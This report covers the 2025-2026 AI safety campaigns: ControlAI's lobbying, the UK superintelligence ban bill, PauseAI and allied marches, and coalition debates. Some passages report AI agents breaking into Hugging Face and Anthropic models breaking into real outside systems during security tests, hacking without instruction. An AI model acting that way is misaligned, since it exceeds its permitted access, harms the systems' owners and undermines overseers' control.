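The study concluded that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate of the group, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign, and recommended that donors give it more. However, The Big Ask recruited faster. The People's Pledge also recruited MPs much faster, signing up 87 in a year against ControlAI's roughly 46 in sixteen months.

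The case for ControlAI therefore depends on how much credit it deserves for working under harder conditions. The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth, had several times the staff and counted signatures on an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that requires little of an MP. The People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a public that already wanted a referendum. ControlAI started with an issue that few politicians had considered. At its launch, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. It is fair to adjust for these differences, but the study also rates ControlAI's request as a high commitment, which is debatable for a four-sentence statement that repeats a promise in the governing party's manifesto.

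ControlAI's average of 94 supporters a year also depends on the starting date, which the study sets at December 2024. Counting from the first briefings in September would lower the average to about 75, still well above that of Zero Hour, the closest match in the study's assessment.

Both of its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclosed this and let ControlAI comment on a draft. Readers can check most of the signatures against the public list of names, but they cannot check the number of meetings or the conversion rate.

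The signatures were also meant to lead to legislation. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, but ControlAI had not changed any law by the time of the study. Ministers decide most of what Parliament passes, and they were hearing mainly from the industry. The study counted at least 530 documented ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

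### The Artificial Superintelligence Bill

Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026. "No company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", he told MPs, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI had written the bill and already presented a draft to the prime minister's office.

ControlAI's published draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its power over the state and does not mention human intelligence. The term covers any AI system that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Developing, deploying or operating such a system would be a crime. An individual could go to prison for life.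 A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order its models destroyed.

Nobody could safely build a system to find out whether it met this definition, so the draft also restricts the steps that might lead to superintelligence. It lists four "precursor skills" that an AI system might exercise without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Deliberately making an AI system materially better at any of them would count as helping to develop superintelligence. So would automating AI research to the point where AI systems chose their own methods without prior human approval. This would outlaw recursive self-improvement in Britain even if the result fell far short of superintelligence.

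The draft relies on control of computing power for enforcement, as PauseAI's treaty proposal does. Large suppliers would keep a register of their customers and report suspicious use. Inspectors could enter company premises and test AI systems without the company watching, and the home secretary could order a suspension.

The bill was always unlikely to become law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a new law but guarantees no time to pass it. Such bills are debated on a few Fridays a year, after those of MPs who won priority in a ballot, and if time runs out, a single objection is enough to block them. They rarely become law without government help. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that MPs often use them to raise awareness instead.

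The government declined to support the bill on the day it appeared, saying that a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill anyway and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reported in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures on the earlier statement, because it explicitly endorsed the bill.

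Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on Friday 13 November. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda and seek a "Manchester Compact" between governments. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out four aims for the compact: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. The announcement did not mention Sobel's bill or a ban.

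Burnham had taken up the letter's request about the G20 but not its main demand. ControlAI's supporters may have influenced him, but he had other reasons to act. Attackers had just hit the government's welfare department, apparently using AI tools, and the AI Security Institute had sent him a warning.

### Objections to a national ban

Ministers had explained their caution before the bill existed. In January 2026 the government replied in the Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and whether it was achievable (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). It preferred to promote safety standards through the G7, the G20 and other international bodies while the AI Security Institute tracked the risks.

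The institute's own letter to Burnham casts doubt on whether better evidence would arrive in time to justify waiting for it. Its leaders wrote that clear signs of recursive self-improvement "may only become available once it is already under way", according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, though they stressed their uncertainty. The letter supports the campaign's case for acting early, but it does not establish that a criminal ban is the right action.

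Critics of a similar American bill say it is too broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. No current system could overpower the army, so this objection applies less to Sobel's main definition than to his restrictions on precursor skills. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown that existing systems can hack without being told to, and a company that trains a better general-purpose model may well improve its hacking as a side effect.

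ControlAI's draft partly addresses this. If a model became materially better at hacking, a court would presume that its developer had taken a substantial risk, but prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. Ministers would specify the required precautions, which would have to be proportionate to the danger. The ban could therefore be narrow or sweeping, depending on regulations that nobody has written, and companies could not know in advance which it would be.

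The hardest objection to answer is that Britain cannot stop superintelligence alone. Under the draft, work done wholly abroad is not an offence, so a company could continue its research in California. Britain would lose the investment and might be no safer, because a system that escaped control elsewhere would still threaten the country.

In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel concedes that his bill might not deliver an international agreement by itself, but he sees it as a way to force the government to confront the problem. The draft would require ministers to seek a worldwide ban and hold international meetings on the subject twice a year. Sobel argues that Britain is well placed to lead because it hosted the first AI safety summit, and that an uncontrollable system would endanger the country that built it as much as any other.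 If he is right about the danger, a country gives up little by banning such systems first. A government that expects to keep control of its systems has no reason to accept this. It would disagree with Sobel about how dangerous superintelligence would be rather than about the design of the bill.

ControlAI is also responding by repeating the campaign in other countries. In Canada, a single staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Miotti testified at parliamentary hearings there. Another staff member works in Germany. In the United States, roughly one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff in more than 90 congressional offices, over a similar period.

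Later in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill that Reason criticised. It would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). An American law would matter far more than a British one, because nearly all the leading companies are based in the United States. But Pinsent Masons thought the bill was unlikely to get far against the Trump administration and a Republican Congress. The Republicans lost both houses in November, but Trump could still veto the bill.

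## Larger marches and the dispute over allies, 2025 to 2026

While ControlAI lobbied legislators, street protests grew, partly because PauseAI had found allies whose main worry was not extinction. One was Pull The Plug, a British group. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, started it at the end of 2025 with Frieda Lurken, one of Extinction Rebellion's founders. The group wants citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI. It describes itself as neither anti-technology nor anti-AI.

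On 28 February 2026 the two groups marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* described a crowd that included opponents of data centres, a computing graduate who feared extinction, and three picture-book authors and illustrators with a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". PauseAI (2026) made a narrower official demand, that the heads of the leading companies publicly support a pause as a first step towards binding international rules.

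Michaël Trazzi, who had gone on hunger strike outside DeepMind the previous September, took a similar demand to San Francisco with a new organisation, Stop the AI Race. On 21 March its supporters marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In its invitation, the group said that Demis Hassabis had told a Davos audience in January that he was open to a conditional pause, and it asked Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to commit to one. Futurism put the crowd at nearly 200, which fits the 189 people on the event page, but *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported only dozens outside Anthropic.

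Trazzi recruited more widely for a second march on 11 July. Shortly beforehand, he wrote in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* that he expected about 200 people from 13 groups, and quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that half would come from "random anti-data-center-type groups". He later called an emergency march to City Hall to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to enforce a pause within the city.

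In the United States, climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national trade unions launched a group called Irreplaceable in August. It held its first nationwide walkout on 20 October, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* and Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) describe two later marches in London. Campaigners for a treaty had also marched on 14 November.

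| Date (2026) | Place | Organisers | Turnout and source | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI UK, Pull The Plug and others | About 300 at its peak (Transformer); 500 over the day (Pull The Plug) | Company chiefs publicly back a pause |
| 21 March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 (Futurism) | Each company promises to pause if the others do |
| 20 October | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | About two dozen in San Francisco (KQED) | A freeze while Congress writes rules |
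| 21 November | London | PauseAI UK | Nearly 1,000 (Ciudad CCS) | A treaty to halt training of the most advanced models |
| 5 December | London | Extinction Rebellion, Pull The Plug | Hundreds (Mills) | State control of AI and of data centre growth |

Some much larger attendance figures for February are wrong. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) reported "thousands" of marchers, and Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026) reported tens of thousands. The organisers claimed no more than 500, and they had no reason to undercount.

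PauseAI UK had wanted its next march to be at least twice the size of February's, and the march was about three times as large. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's organiser had estimated that attendance was doubling roughly every seven months. Between February and November, it doubled about every five months. Even so, a crowd of 1,000 that doubled every seven months would take almost six years to reach a million, the figure in the organiser's most ambitious scenario. That scenario relies on a serious AI accident to speed up growth.

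### The surge of September 2026

A small version of such a shock came in September. By the 9th, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during security tests. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face. Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could soon wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, said he personally saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026). Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had also signed a statement asking the American government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

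PauseAI volunteers organised an emergency protest. One of them was Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who had put her degree on hold because she thought extinction could come within two years. She told Huck, in *The people fighting back against an AI future*, that she cried about it a few times a week. Protesters went to Downing Street in mid-month, and Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the message had suddenly clicked.

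The evidence for tens of thousands of new sign-ups is thin. Foot gave no exact number and did not say who had counted or what people had signed up to do. Miller spoke only of "huge numbers of people joining for the first time". The November march is better evidence that interest had risen, but it also shows that few of the new supporters were ready to march. Even if "tens of thousands" meant only 20,000, a crowd of 1,000 would equal just 5% of that number, and some of the marchers must have been earlier members. Many of the others may live far from London, and a march takes most of a Saturday, much longer than signing up.

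Some sceptics thought the warnings were marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Miller called this understandable but wrong, and said that many of the world's leading scientists agree about the risk. Still, the industry's history adds to the suspicion. In a survey of AI safety experts, the researcher Daniel Filan compared the industry to three big oil companies whose founders had all been "super concerned about climate change".

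### Two marches to Downing Street

The London marches of 21 November and 5 December both went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, but their organisers had chosen different allies. PauseAI UK marched for a treaty, and one of its marchers cited the ozone treaty as a precedent, as PauseAI's founder had.

Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug carried giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug complained of copyright theft, misinformation, surveillance, data centres and harm to marginalised groups, and asked for democratic oversight, but did not mention extinction or a pause. Supporters could join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, student or trade union bloc. Pull The Plug's demands were compatible with a pause, and some placards on 5 December read "Stop AI before it stops us", but a minister could meet most of them while companies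 kept working towards superintelligence.

The joint march in February had already exposed the difficulty. One man who expected superintelligence to kill everyone had come to support a pause. After hearing speeches against monopolies and nuclear-powered data centres, he concluded that he had joined a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". At the assembly afterwards, extinction came first in a long list of worries, while people at another table said they could all agree that users should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp. Another marcher, sayyesdono, made the opposite complaint in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, objecting to "AI hype" from speakers who treated the technology as transformative and calling this the worst possible basis for a popular front.

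PauseAI UK considered the march a great success and said the two groups were equally represented. A participant who looked at the sign-ups guessed that Pull The Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. If so, PauseAI brought about 75 people, only slightly more than the 60 at its DeepMind protest eight months earlier, and Pull The Plug accounted for nearly all the growth. By November PauseAI UK could draw a much larger crowd under its own name.

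Potential allies may also use tactics that PauseAI forbids. Students occupied OpenAI's Washington office in August, and climate and community groups occupied the lobby of Anthropic's New York office in November.

### The case against a mass movement

In September 2025, the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the case for extinction risk is too complicated to attract large crowds to protests, so organisers would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and big technology companies. He expected these causes, which have simpler demands, to take over the movement.

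Leicht also thought that a mass movement could not keep up with the technology, because supporters often see a new demand as a betrayal, while experts keep changing their minds about which AI policies would help. His examples of demands that had already become unworkable were a pause at GPT-4's level and a training threshold of around 10²⁵ operations. PauseAI had put both in its 2024 proposal and replaced the first within months. Its growth since then suggests that the change did little harm, probably because people join to support a pause rather than a particular threshold. *One year of PauseAI UK* makes the related point that a group with its main demand in its name cannot easily drift away from it.

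Leicht's worry about credibility is harder to dismiss. In 2025, 99 American senators voted to reject a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, after the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn had voiced public opposition to it. Leicht thought this worked because the anger was clearly genuine. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year organising it, the moratorium's supporters could have called it fake, and officials might then have dismissed even people who had never heard of those donors.

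Leicht also expected the public to judge AI safety experts by the movement's worst moments. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack, but now had the kind of association Leicht had warned about. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* drew the opposite lesson, that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and noted that decades of climate activism had produced little violence against oil executives.

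PauseAI US has always welcomed people who want a pause for whatever reason. It describes itself as a coalition that includes artists, members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries. Its director, Holly Elmore, has said that its protests are often small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". That gives the group a practical reason to recruit marchers from outside the AI safety community.

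The international PauseAI has since broken with Elmore's group. In the discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one commenter thought that people in a sensible society would see those who build advanced AI as "reckless" or "creepy" rather than as an elite. Another suggested that a funder could offer Elmore a deal to give up the PauseAI name. PauseAI UK had a milder version of this argument after the February march, when a chant of "Techbros, back in the basement!" led to a long debate in its group chat about whether to use the word "techbro".

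### Artists and trade unions

AI safety advocates were discussing an alliance with artists as early as 2023. An activist already in touch with artists and data workers asked AI safety donors to fund lawsuits against companies that trained models on books and pictures without permission. The activist believed the law was on the artists' side, especially in the European Union. Companies could lobby to weaken a new safety law, but in court they could only defend themselves. Funding the lawsuits might also ease the hostility between AI safety advocates and researchers who study AI's present harms, who resented that the safety camp had much more money.

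One critic replied that nuisance lawsuits would alienate sympathetic company employees while barely slowing the companies down. Another thought that laws on pollution or pay addressed the wrong problem, because an AI system that runs on clean energy is just as dangerous. A supporter compared the situation to a campaign against a coal power station. Even if local residents' only objection is that the station will spoil their view, the supporter argued, an environmentalist should help them because a delay may end the project.

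The comparison works if delay is enough. A coal company that loses a site may struggle to find another. An AI company that loses a copyright case might pay for licences instead, which the richest companies could most easily afford. Artists would then have what they wanted, but the companies would have just as much reason to build superintelligence.

Trade unions offer more members and political influence than artists do. Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that the people AI harms most will fight hardest. He also says Congress will regulate AI one way or another, and will listen to whichever organised groups turn up. He attributes both job losses and the risk of extinction to a few investors and executives who answer to nobody.

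Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* quoted Leicht's reply that labour and environmental groups have bigger lobbies than people who worry about catastrophe, and will prevail whenever the two sides' interests conflict. One of his examples shows how this could happen. If companies stopped releasing their most advanced models and used them only internally, it would look like a victory and might protect some jobs, but those models could still help build their successors, with less outside scrutiny.

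Leicht does not oppose working with artists or unions, but he wants each group to campaign separately on its own issue. His model is Encode, a youth group that made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such campaigns could help restrain AI companies without being called an AI safety movement. He and McCoy therefore disagree mostly about whether to unite these groups in one movement, which few have tried to do. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that almost no major AI safety organisation had done any coalition-building.

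### Populists of the left and right

In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. A month later Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to ban new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share out its profits and keep electricity bills down. When they announced the bill, Sanders talked at length about extinction, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. Transformer called the safety camp "a very junior partner" in this coalition and criticised the bill for not defining "safe" or explaining how to reach a treaty.

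Sanders's next bill, in September, would ban superintelligence outright, so at least one populist moved closer to the safety camp's position after allying with it. This shift depends heavily on Sanders himself. His adviser Faiz Shakir has accused established AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development", and safety advocates and progressives were on opposite sides in primaries in North Carolina and California.

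The populist right had already shown its strength in the fight over the moratorium. In March 2026 Bannon signed a Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Intelligibberish thought this would make it hard for either party to dismiss the subject. Their signatures do not show that the two camps would accept the same law.

PauseAI US wants to keep the support of both left and right. Felix De Simone, its organising director, came from environmental campaigning and says AI must "at all costs" avoid becoming a partisan issue in the United States, as climate change did. Marches may make this harder. After the February march in London, one commenter called protest "a leftist medium" and said the people skilled at it do not think like AI safety people. Another pointed to the March for Life, an annual anti-abortion march in the United States that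 they said had drawn six-figure crowds for more than twenty years.

### Which message works

Polls give some support to those who would lead with everyday harms. The 2025 Seismic Report found that extinction ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group, and that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Research by Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. Yet 64% of American adults in a poll cited by Intelligibberish agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe. People may well favour a halt when polled and still worry more about their jobs.

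None of these polls tested which appeal would bring someone to a protest, but the events of autumn 2026 suggest that warnings about extinction draw more people than broader appeals do. PauseAI UK's biggest ever influx followed such warnings, and its march for a treaty drew a bigger crowd than the broader march a fortnight later. In San Francisco, Irreplaceable, which was backed by unions and climate groups, drew about two dozen people, compared with nearly 200 for Stop the AI Race in March. These comparisons are rough. Irreplaceable's walkout was on a Tuesday, PauseAI UK had thousands of new contacts to invite, and the September warnings carried unusual weight because they came from inside Anthropic.

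A narrow demand can also attract people with broad concerns. A PauseAI organiser estimated in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The organiser called the danger of PauseAI becoming a general anti-AI group "a real one", and tries to prevent it by focusing the group's message to politicians and journalists on extinction. If the estimate is right, PauseAI has already recruited many of the people McCoy wants to reach, without adopting their demands.

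The American midterm elections in November 2026 are weak evidence for either side. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, which suggests they expected these subjects to sway voters more than the risk of extinction would. According to Transformer's analysis of the results, AI decided few contests beyond some local races and ballot measures. The analysis also found that pro-safety campaign groups did well and the industry's did poorly, although the industry's main network, Leading the Future, claimed to have raised $140 million.
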